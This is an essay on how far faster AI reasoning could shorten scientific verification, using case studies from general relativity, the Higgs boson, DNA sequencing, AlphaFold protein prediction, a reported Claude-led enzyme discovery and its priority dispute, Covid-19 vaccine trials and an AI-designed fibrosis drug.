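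Einstein could have learned more from Mercury as early as 1913, when he and his friend Michele Besso calculated what his draft theory implied for the planet's perihelion motion. They first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had overestimated the Sun's mass by a factor of ten. The correct figure was 18, less than half of what they needed to explain the anomaly. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that Einstein kept quiet about this result and carried on with the theory. They call this perfectly rational, since a theory that explains only part of an anomaly is disappointing but not refuted.

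Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, thinks a separate mistake kept Einstein working with equations that didn't fit Mercury's orbit. He had checked whether the equations handled rotation properly, made several errors, and got the answer he wanted. He probably hoped that an extra term would eventually correct the result for Mercury as well. Besso seems to have warned him about rotation in August 1913, but Einstein found the error only when he redid the calculation in 1915. He then returned to an expression he had written down in 1912 and dropped because he couldn't see how it reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity.

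Someone who avoided Einstein's mistakes in algebra and arithmetic might have had something close to general relativity two or three years earlier, with no new data. This is good evidence that better thinking can replace experiments. The argument relies partly on hindsight, since we know which of his abandoned ideas was right. But the mistakes were ordinary, and a careful AI could have caught them in seconds.

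Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to say how an old observation can support a new theory at all. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory *T* after learning evidence *e*:

P(*T* | *e*) = P(*T*) × P(*e* | *T*) / P(*e*)

If everybody already knows *e*, then P(*e*) and P(*e* | *T*) are both 1. The rule then leaves P(*T*) unchanged, and Mercury's orbit seems to give no support to relativity. Weinstein attributes this puzzle to the philosopher Clark Glymour, and a reply to Bas van Fraassen. According to the reply, physicists learned a new fact about the theory in 1915, which was that it implied the 43 arcseconds. Weinstein finds the reply reasonable but doesn't think it fully solves the problem. If van Fraassen is right, working out what a theory implies can be as informative as a measurement, and it goes as fast as the reasoner can calculate.

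Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that most physicists who commented in the first two or three years after the eclipse gave Mercury's orbit and light bending equal weight, and that over the next couple of decades the experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence. This contradicts the supplement's claim that scientists refused to count Mercury because the data were older than the theory. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist who explicitly preferred light bending because it had been predicted in advance. Mercury was strong evidence partly because theorists had spent decades looking for a Newtonian explanation and found nothing plausible, while nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of light bending. That kind of search is also thinking, so a faster thinker could do it in much less than decades.

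### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier's career shows that an explanation can fit old data well and still be wrong. Uranus had been straying from its predicted path, and he worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course. In 1846 he sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin, who found Neptune the night he received the letter, within one degree of the predicted place. Thirteen years later Le Verrier explained Mercury's anomaly in the same way, by a planet or a group of smaller bodies closer to the Sun. A French doctor then reported seeing something cross the Sun's face, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist.

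The reasoning was the same both times, and the second prediction had a better track record behind it and an eyewitness. Only observation could show that the first planet existed and the second didn't. Confirming the first was also much quicker than ruling out the second, because one sighting is enough to show that a planet exists, while ruling one out takes more than one failed search.

A better reasoner could, to some extent, have trusted Einstein's explanation of Mercury and distrusted Le Verrier's. Norton (2007), in *History of Science and the Material Theory of Induction*, stresses that general relativity had nothing to adjust. Einstein had arrived at it from general requirements that had little to do with planets, and if it had given 20 arcseconds, he could not have changed the result. Le Verrier could give Vulcan whatever mass and orbit the anomaly required. The astronomer Asaph Hall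 had even more freedom in 1894, when he proposed that gravity weakens with distance *r* as 1/*r*^(2+λ) instead of 1/*r*². An orbit then takes 360/√(1 − λ) degrees to complete. With λ = 0.0000001574, Mercury overshoots by about a tenth of an arcsecond on each orbit, or 42 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it makes in a century. Hall got the right answer for Mercury because he had picked λ to produce it, but his law then gave Venus and the Earth too much extra motion.

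When the evidence was found matters less than whether the theory was built to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* traces a version of this idea to John Maynard Keynes, who held that a hypothesis not designed around the data usually has some other support. An explanation with adjustable quantities can still be true. Le Verrier fitted Neptune's orbit to the data, and astronomers then found the planet. But a good fit is weaker evidence when the quantities are adjustable, so there is more reason to check the explanation.

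The same caution applies to an AI that produces many theories. Suppose wrong theories are equally likely to predict any extra motion from 0 to 100 arcseconds. One in ten will pass by luck, with a prediction between 40 and 50. If a single theory already had an even chance of being right, passing raises its odds to ten to one. But an AI that tried a thousand wrong theories would find about a hundred that passed. It would need three independent observations of this quality to bring the expected number of wrong survivors down to one. The more theories an AI generates, the sooner it will need new evidence to rule out the wrong ones.

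### What the eclipse added

Two British expeditions photographed the 1919 eclipse with three telescopes. The best, at Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 ± 0.18 arcseconds. Another, photographing through cloud on the island of Principe, gave 1.61 ± 0.45. The third, also at Sobral, had gone out of focus. Its plates gave either 0.93 or 1.52 depending on how the distortion was corrected, so the astronomers discarded them. In 1980 Glymour and his fellow philosopher John Earman argued that discarding the plates had been biased. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody redid the statistics and found that every standard way of combining all three sets gives a value slightly but not significantly above Einstein's. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, who had supported the expeditions, was fully satisfied only after the eclipse of 1922.

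The people who understood general relativity kept developing it without waiting for this evidence. Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of the equations in January 1916, Willem de Sitter explained the theory in English the same year, and Einstein went on to study gravitational waves. So the supplement is largely right that the four-year wait after 1915 blocked little. But very few people were working on the theory. Brush credits the eclipse with forcing other physicists to take it seriously, and some of them might have started sooner if the eclipse had happened in 1916. An AI that trusts its own calculations could skip this delay in acceptance.

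Its trust might not be deserved. After the eclipse, Einstein told a student that he had known the theory was correct all along. But in the spring of 1915, according to Weinstein, he had written to the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita that he was more convinced than ever of the draft theory, which was wrong. He sounded about equally sure both times, so his confidence couldn't distinguish the two theories the way Mercury's orbit could.

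The supplement also suggests that a capable civilisation could have tested relativity faster by observing the effects of black holes or, if it already had spaceflight, in less than a day by checking clocks on satellites. Developing spaceflight would itself take a lot of engineering. People in the 1910s looked for quicker tests with what they had. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich obtained copies of photographs from earlier eclipses, including those of 1901, 1905 and 1908, which Perrine had taken to look for planets inside Mercury's orbit. The plates had recorded the bent starlight, but they covered too little sky, with exposures that were too short and the Sun off-centre, so Freundlich could get nothing from them. In October 1913 Einstein wrote to the American astronomer George Ellery Hale, hoping to find a method that needed no eclipse (*The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational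 Lensing*, 2019), but he still had to wait for one.

Yudkowsky has made a much stronger claim about existing data. He says that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by titotal, quotes and examines this claim. Yudkowsky allows that the superintelligence might still prefer Newton's mechanics, which would be reasonable because a falling apple fits both theories. A discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit separated the two. Astronomers had to measure it with telescopes over many years before anyone could reason from it.

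### Forty-eight years to the Higgs boson

The Higgs boson is the particle associated with a field thought to give other elementary particles their mass. To show that it exists, physicists had to produce it in very high-energy collisions. CERN, a laboratory near Geneva, built LEP, which collided electrons with their antiparticles, and its successor, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons.

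| Years | What took the time | What faster thinking could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–1976 | Few physicists took the prediction seriously, and theorists began to work out how to look for the particle | Most of it |
| 1976–1989 | Planning, funding and building LEP | The planning |
| 1989–2000 | LEP ran without finding the particle | Little, with that machine |
| 2000–2008 | CERN closed LEP and completed the LHC | Some design and coordination |
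| 2008–2009 | Repairs to the LHC | All of it, if better checks had prevented the damage |
| 2009–2012 | Collecting and analysing collisions | Some, by learning more from each collision |

The boundaries are rough, since planning for the LHC began before LEP ran. *Higgs Physics* (2013) dates the first survey of what LEP might find to 1976 and the first physics workshop for the LHC to 1984. The clearest waste was the early neglect, because according to the same source, few people took the prediction seriously for a decade or more. *An Updated Historical Profile of the Higgs Boson* (Ellis, Gaillard and Nanopoulos, 2015) dates the first studies of how the particle might be produced and decay to the early 1970s. A fast reasoner could have done those studies almost at once.

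The table has no separate row for money because it was a cause of delay throughout. *Higgs Searches at LEP and at the Tevatron*, written soon after LEP closed, noted that CERN still had many costs to cover if the LHC was to start in 2007. The first beams circulated on 10 September 2008, and *Higgs Turns 10* (2022) records that repairs were still under way in November 2009.

Perhaps an AI would have skipped LEP and built the LHC straight away, saving many years. But each failed earlier search narrowed the range of masses the particle could have, as *Higgs in a box* (2022) points out. Even counting from the day LEP closed, with the planning done, the project took almost twelve years. Most of that time went into building the instrument, which more workers, more money or better factories might have sped up. Hardly any of it was spent waiting for nature in Kelly's sense, since a collision is over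 in a tiny fraction of a second.

### Why one hint was not enough

Once the machine was ready, physicists still needed a great many collisions. ATLAS, one of the two teams behind the discovery, based *Observation of a new particle* (2012) on about 700 trillion of them, of which perhaps 200,000 produced a Higgs boson. Most of those bosons decayed into particles that ordinary collisions make in far greater numbers, so the team had to look for a small excess over a large background.

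Particle physicists measure such an excess in sigmas, the size of a typical random fluctuation. They claim a discovery at five sigma, which background alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries. It would reach three sigma about once in 740 tries, and physicists look for excesses at many possible masses. With a hundred independent places to look, the chance of at least one three-sigma fluke is about 13%. The signal grows in proportion to the amount of data, while random fluctuations grow with its square root, so getting from three sigma to five takes about 2.8 times as many collisions. ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma. With more collisions per second, it would have reached that level sooner, because no collision depends on the result of another.

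LEP's last months show how a lower standard of evidence can mislead. Physicists had estimated the Higgs boson's mass from precise measurements of other particles, which it affects slightly even when no Higgs boson is produced. They got about 118 GeV, with a range from 76 to 181. (A proton's mass is about 1 GeV.) LEP then recorded an excess of almost three sigma at 115 GeV. *Higgs Searches at LEP and at the Tevatron* called the agreement remarkable and estimated that six more months could have turned the hint into a discovery. CERN closed the machine anyway. Physicists found the particle in 2012 at about 125 GeV, so the excess at 115 was not the Higgs boson. The agreement was weak evidence because the predicted range was so wide that a fluke at 90 would also have fit it.

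By mid-2011, old measurements and failed searches had together greatly narrowed the range of possible masses for the Higgs, and *Higgs Physics* calls the prediction impressively successful. A good reasoner could therefore have known the particle's mass fairly well if it existed, but the calculation assumed that it did. Ellis and colleagues write that physicists had not completely ruled out alternatives such as compositeness, in which the Higgs is made of smaller parts. Many also expected the Higgs to come with a family of other particles predicted by the theory of supersymmetry. By 2015 the LHC had found no sign of them, though they might still exist at higher energies.

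Supersymmetry shows the risk of judging theories by their elegance. Paul Dirac, whom Brush quotes, thought general relativity was so beautiful that it had to be substantially correct, whatever a particular observation seemed to show. He was right about relativity. Many physicists also found supersymmetry attractive, but it took a collider to show that the particles were not where they had expected them.

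### How far existing evidence can go

Mercury's orbit could test general relativity in place of the eclipse because astronomers had already measured it precisely enough to distinguish the new theory's prediction from the old one's. An AI given the physics of November 1915 could reasonably have accepted general relativity that month, at least as a basis for further work. The case for waiting would have been stronger if an error had risked serious harm, since the hypothetical planet Vulcan had also fitted the measurements.

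Existing data could narrow the search for the Higgs boson but couldn't finish it. An AI given the physics of 1964 might have saved most of the first twelve years and some of the planning after that. It would then have needed a collider, because the remaining theories differed mainly in what they predicted at energies nobody had yet reached.

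## DNA sequencing and protein structure: when a slow test becomes fast or is replaced

Two tests in molecular biology that once took years can now take hours or minutes, which is evidence that verification can sometimes be sped up. Engineers built better instruments for reading a person's DNA. Finding a protein's shape got faster because a computer can often predict it well enough that nobody needs to measure it.

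### From thirteen years to four hours

A human genome is about three billion chemical letters long, and sequencing means reading those letters in order. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), it finished in 2003, two years early, after sequencing with 99.99% accuracy about 99% of the regions that contain genes.

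*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses the Human Genome Project to show how people find and remove bottlenecks, and claims that it came in $300 million under budget. The early finish is well documented, but 13% early is a modest gain. The saving is less certain. NHGRI says the project cost less than the original estimate, but also that precise accounting was difficult. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *human genome project budget* add up to about $3.8 billion for the United States alone, not adjusted for inflation. They also show annual spending rising fivefold between 1990 and 2003, so some of the speed probably came from money.

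Changes in method, mostly after the project ended, saved far more time. The project used a technique that Frederick Sanger published in 1977. Chemists make many copies of a DNA fragment, and each copy stops growing at a labeled letter. Sorting the copies by length gives one read, which is the order of about 500 letters. Covering the whole genome eight times, to catch errors and find overlaps, takes about 48 million reads. A machine of the late 1990s could do 96 reads in about three hours. One machine would have needed around 170 years, but a thousand could have finished in two months because no read depends on the result of another.

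From about 2005, new machines read millions of DNA fragments at once, and later ones read billions. According to NHGRI's records, sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in October 2007. A year later, after the big laboratories had switched to the new machines, it cost about $340,000, and by 2022 about $500. Manufacturers have since advertised prices between $80 and $200, though these generally exclude staff and analysis.

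Most of this improvement was in throughput. A large modern machine takes about two days to read 128 genomes, or one every 22 minutes on average, but a doctor with a single urgent patient still waits two days. Reducing that wait took separate work. In 2025 a team from Roche, Broad Clinical Labs and Boston Children's Hospital went from a DNA sample to a list of genetic variants in under four hours.

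Comparing four hours with thirteen years exaggerates the improvement, because today's laboratories match their fragments against a finished reference genome, while the Human Genome Project had to produce one. Its reference left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that short fragments couldn't place. Researchers filled in nearly all of that only in 2022, with instruments that read much longer pieces.

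Amdahl's law also limits the gain from faster sequencing when sequencing is one step among several. Suppose a biologist alters a gene, grows the cells for a week and then spends two days sequencing them. Cutting the sequencing to four hours shortens the round from nine days to just over seven. To go much faster, the biologist would need cells that grow faster or an experiment that doesn't require growing cells.

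Spescha (2026) argues in *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* that sciences of small, clearly defined objects advance quickly because their tests are fast, cheap and easy to run in parallel. DNA fits this description about as well as anything. Sequencing is therefore good evidence that premise 2 fails for some tests, but a poor guide to how much tests on whole animals or people could speed up.

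### How to measure a protein's shape, and how to predict it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. The traditional way to find it is X-ray crystallography. Biochemists first produce and purify the protein, then try to grow a crystal in which billions of copies line up. This can take weeks or years, and some proteins never crystallise. X-rays passing through the crystal leave a pattern of spots on a detector, from which the researchers calculate where the protein's electrons are:

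ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2πh·x − φ(h))

ρ(x) is the density of electrons at point x, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and h labels the spots. The brightness of each spot gives the strength of a wave, |F(h)|, but the detector can't record the wave's phase, φ(h), which determines where its peaks fall. Researchers must recover the phases in other ways, such as adding heavy atoms to the crystal or starting from the known structure of a similar protein. Max Perutz began working on haemoglobin in 1937 and determined its structure in 1959. Modern X-ray sources can collect the data in minutes, so most of the remaining time goes into preparing and crystallizing the protein.

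AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, needs only a protein's amino acid sequence as input. It looks up related sequences from other species. Two positions that tend to change together over evolution probably touch in the folded protein, since a change at one often has to make up for a change at the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns learned from known structures to predict the position of every atom, and gives a confidence score for each part. For a typical protein this takes minutes to hours.

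Biologists have tested such predictions every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet released. Teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If the four percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5.

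AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experiment. On the hardest proteins, which had no similar known structure to copy, its median score was 87.0, while its predecessor had scored just under 60 in 2018. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, leaving out the worst 5% of each chain, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

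One of the contest proteins came from the laboratory of Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen. His group had already made the slow X-ray measurements but had failed for about a decade to turn them into a structure. AlphaFold's prediction gave them a starting point for estimating the missing phases, and they solved the structure in half an hour using the data they already had.

### Why prediction could replace the experiment

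AlphaFold had a very large body of past experiments to learn from. Researchers had been depositing protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since 1971, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. Repeating that work would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of $100,000 per structure on average. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* also attributes AlphaFold's strength to narrow, specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. An AI in 1971 with the same algorithm and unlimited computing power would have had only the archive's first seven structures to learn from.

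Past data are useful only if new cases follow the same rules. New proteins do, because the physics of folding doesn't vary between laboratories or over time. Successful shapes also recur across evolution, so even an unfamiliar protein often has parts that resemble something in the archive.

CASP also gave biologists a reason to trust a prediction without measuring the protein. Nobody outside the experiments knew the answers, so a team couldn't tune its program to fit them or report only its successes. The 2020 contest used roughly a hundred proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had released over 200 million predicted structures, almost none of which anyone had checked individually. The blind test on a small sample made it reasonable to use the unchecked predictions, at least when the protein was like those in the contest and AlphaFold's confidence was high.

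So a prediction can replace a test when there are many past results, new cases follow the same stable pattern, and a trusted blind check has shown that the method works. A more capable AI might need fewer past results, as Einstein did with Mercury. It might also not need the blind check if it could accurately judge its own reliability, though it would need some measured outcomes to confirm that its judgment was accurate.

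### Where predictions still need an experiment

AlphaFold and its successors do badly mostly on proteins for which these conditions fail. Ordinary folds are no longer much of a problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that for every target in the 2024 contest, at least one team predicted the right overall fold. The remaining errors are in the details, which can matter a great deal for designing a drug.

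*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions directly with X-ray measurements. The average correlation was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the structures that experimenters had deposited. Some of the gap is natural variation, since a protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. Two crystal structures of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while a prediction differed from a crystal structure by 1.0.

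When DeepMind applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins in 2021, it confidently predicted the positions of 58% of the amino acids. Much of the rest belongs to stretches that have no fixed shape, so there is no single structure to predict. Other proteins switch between two quite different folds. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaFold predicted both folds for 35% of the switching proteins that had probably been in its training data. Outside the training data, it did so for only one protein in seven, even after about 280,000 predictions.

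Newer programs, including AlphaFold 3, also predict where a small molecule such as a drug will attach to a protein. In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested several of these programs on 2,600 protein-molecule pairs released after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply as the pairs became less like those in the training data.

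Knowing where a molecule attaches to a protein also doesn't tell us how strongly it binds. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein-Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest's best predictions of binding strength had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measured values. This means the best method picked the stronger binder of two molecules about 71% of the time. Errors in the laboratory measurements limited the achievable score to about 86%. The developers of a newer program, Boltz-2, reported in 2025 that it beat all the contestants on the same molecules, but they ran it after the contest had ended, so this was not a blind test.

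**Mutations.** Changing one amino acid can ruin a protein, but it barely alters the set of related sequences that AlphaFold relies on. *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (Pak, Markhieva and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of only −0.17 between the change in AlphaFold's confidence and the measured change in stability. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) replaced every amino acid in a protein's binding site for ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This should have removed most of what held the ATP in place, yet AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put it there. The programs seem to have learned where ATP usually goes in proteins of this kind, which works well unless someone changes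 the protein in a way that evolution hasn't.

This limits how much testing prediction can replace when an AI invents new proteins, since an invented protein is more likely than a natural one to differ from the proteins in past data. The AI could avoid most of the problem by designing proteins close to familiar ones, or it could run experiments chosen to fill gaps in the data. Either approach would probably still need some tests, but far fewer than trial and error.

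### An enzyme system with an unknown function

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, announced the first result from the AI company's new biology laboratory. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe how copies of the company's Claude model searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the agents gathered over 200,000 possible examples, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to around twenty. About 950 agents did this in about 21 hours. Anthropic says it would take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

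One agent was examining a virus that infects bacteria when it noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences near the gene for one of these enzymes. Its instructions hadn't mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. Anthropic called the combination of enzyme, repeats and a neighbouring gene ART. A 2021 paper on a virus from American pig farms had already identified the enzyme and proposed an associated RNA, but it had not described the repeats or the neighbouring gene, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026).

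The models' success at finding the repeats depended on reading the DNA directly. When Anthropic pasted the sequences into the prompt, its four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When Anthropic instead supplied the sequences as files, along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. This supports the view that attention can be in shorter supply than data.

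Anthropic's scientists then tested part of the idea. They searched data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that a similar virus produces during infection, and found large amounts of RNA from the repeats. As with Mercury's orbit, somebody had already made the necessary measurement for another purpose. The scientists also put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which produced the same kind of small RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or uses these RNAs, and nobody at Anthropic knows what the system does.

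The resemblance to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, is also partial. The repeats are 120 to 220 letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins are missing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding "preliminary" but said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

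Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The reporter Carl Zimmer gives the fullest account in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group says it recognised the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, partly by analysing the same 2022 infection data. None of this had appeared in a journal, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude while using it for his work.

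The evidence that Mestre's group made the discovery first is fairly strong. The *New York Times* reviewed messages and figures documenting the research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. It is much less clear whether the group's work influenced Claude's search. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. According to Scripps News, Mestre told CNN that he can't disprove this and now finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand and guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

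Claude's 21 hours can't fairly be compared with Mestre's four years because the two did different work. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports his view that the systems are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template, and are nothing like CRISPR. If he is right, his group had also worked on what the enzyme does, which Anthropic has yet to establish. Outsiders can't check this until the group publishes. It is fairer to compare Claude's time with the weeks or months a scientist would need for the search alone, and even that assumes Claude had no help from Mestre's results.

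Prediction can't yet replace the experiments that remain. Only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, so there are few past results to learn from, and nobody has run a blind test of how well an AI can predict the function of such a system. But these experiments can be fast. *E. coli* can double in about twenty minutes, and a round of tests on bacteria and their viruses often takes days. Twenty rounds in a row, at a week each, would take less than five months. A treatment based on the system would take much longer, because it would also need trials in people.

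## New medicines: what clinical trials can and cannot compress

Drugs that work in bacteria or mice usually fail in people. Companies test them in clinical trials, in which volunteers take the drug under controlled conditions. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years, and only about 7.9% of the drugs that enter it are approved. If slow testing limits a fast-thinking AI anywhere, it should do so in drug development.

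### Where the years go

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the American market, normally expects a new drug to go through three phases of trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects the agency's typical figures:

| Phase | What it establishes | People | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the drug is safe enough to continue, and at what dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
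| 2 | Whether it seems to help patients, and with what side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe in a larger group | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

The phases mostly run in sequence, because companies use phase 1 results to choose the dose for phase 2, and nobody wants to give a drug to thousands of patients before it has helped a smaller group of about a hundred.

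Recruitment is mostly administrative, since hospitals have to agree contracts, get ethical approval and find eligible patients. Biology determines how long dosing and waiting for the outcome take. A year-long treatment takes a year, and the wait for an outcome varies a lot between diseases: psoriasis can clear up within weeks, while a scarred lung gets worse over months or years. The need to count enough outcomes is statistical, because patients differ and a few recoveries could be luck. The regulator's final review is also administrative.

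Better thinking could help a lot with the statistics. Suppose patients' results vary with a standard deviation σ, and the drug changes the average by δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a trial that compares the drug with a placebo needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (σ / δ)²

people in each group. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients, so an AI that designed better drugs could test them in smaller trials. Each patient would still have to take the drug for just as long.

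Even if a drug works very well, testing its safety still takes many people. If none of the *n* people who take it has a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A trial that gives the drug to 1,500 people and finds no cases therefore can't rule out a side effect that affects one in 500.

### Covid-19 vaccines in eleven months

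The Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how far these times can shrink. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine for emergency use on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence was published. It had authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine a week earlier, and Britain had done so on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

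| Moderna's vaccine, 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January: from sequence to design | 2 | Thinking |
| 13 January–16 March: making and checking the first batch, and getting permission to inject it | 63 | Manufacturing, administration |
| 16 March–27 July: phase 1, starting phase 2 and preparing phase 3 | 133 | Biology, administration |
| 27 July–16 November: phase 3 up to the first efficacy result | 112 | Recruitment, biology, statistics |
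| 16 November–18 December: more cases, safety follow-up and review | 32 | Biology, statistics, administration |

An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days. The design was quick because researchers had already answered the hard questions in earlier experiments. Some had worked on the related coronavirus that causes MERS and learned how to hold its spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Others had spent decades making messenger RNA suitable for injection. Scientists published the sequence of HIV in 1985, but there is still no vaccine, because HIV is a harder target and researchers had no similar head start.

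Companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps that they usually take one after another. Moderna ran animal studies alongside phase 1 instead of finishing them first. It started phase 2 on 29 May, before publishing any phase 1 results, and phase 3 less than two weeks after publishing them. Pfizer and BioNTech put all the phases into one combined protocol. Manufacturers made millions of doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators read the data as they came in. This was expensive, because a failed vaccine would have meant throwing the doses away, but it didn't weaken the evidence of efficacy.

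Phase 3 had a delay that nobody could overlap. About 30,000 volunteers received two injections of vaccine or placebo, 28 days apart, and Moderna counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. So no volunteer could contribute a case for the first 42 days. After that, the length of the trial depended on how quickly people fell ill:

expected cases = number of people × yearly rate of illness × years of follow-up

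In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed Covid-19. The two groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94%. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 5.7% a year. At a tenth of that rate, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or about ten times as much follow-up to collect as many cases. It had planned to first analyze the results after 53 people had fallen ill, but infections rose so quickly that autumn that there were 95 cases by the time of that analysis, 90 of them in the placebo group.

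More infections would not have brought authorisation forward by much, because the FDA also wanted at least half the volunteers to be followed for two months after their second dose to check whether the vaccine caused harm.

Nobody could know in December 2020 whether protection from Covid vaccines would last a year, because the first volunteer had been vaccinated only nine months earlier. An AI could have guessed that protection would fade, since people often catch the coronaviruses that cause colds again after a year or so, but it could hardly have worked out how fast. The efficacy of Pfizer's vaccine fell from 96% in the first two months to 84% after four months, and then new variants emerged. The trials were also too small to reveal rare harms. Moderna's vaccine group had about 15,000 people, so even if none of them had a particular side effect, it could still affect one person in 5,000.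 AstraZeneca's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one person in 50,000 to 100,000, and doctors found them only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

A takeoff that had to wait for a vaccine like this one could happen in a year, but not in days or weeks. If it needed several such trials in a row, it would take more than a year.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

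Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within three or four years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose what the drug should act on and to design the molecule. One program ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting genes, and the text of papers and grant applications. The enzyme TNIK came first, although nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease. A second program generated molecules to fit TNIK's known structure. The first promising molecules bound tightly, but they barely dissolved in water and liver preparations broke them down too fast, so chemists had to improve them.

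Finding a target and developing a drug candidate ready for the safety studies that precede human trials took about 18 months. This usually takes at least five or six years. Phase 1 then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes a 12-week trial of rentosertib in 71 patients, of whom 54 received one of three doses of the drug and 17 received a placebo. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

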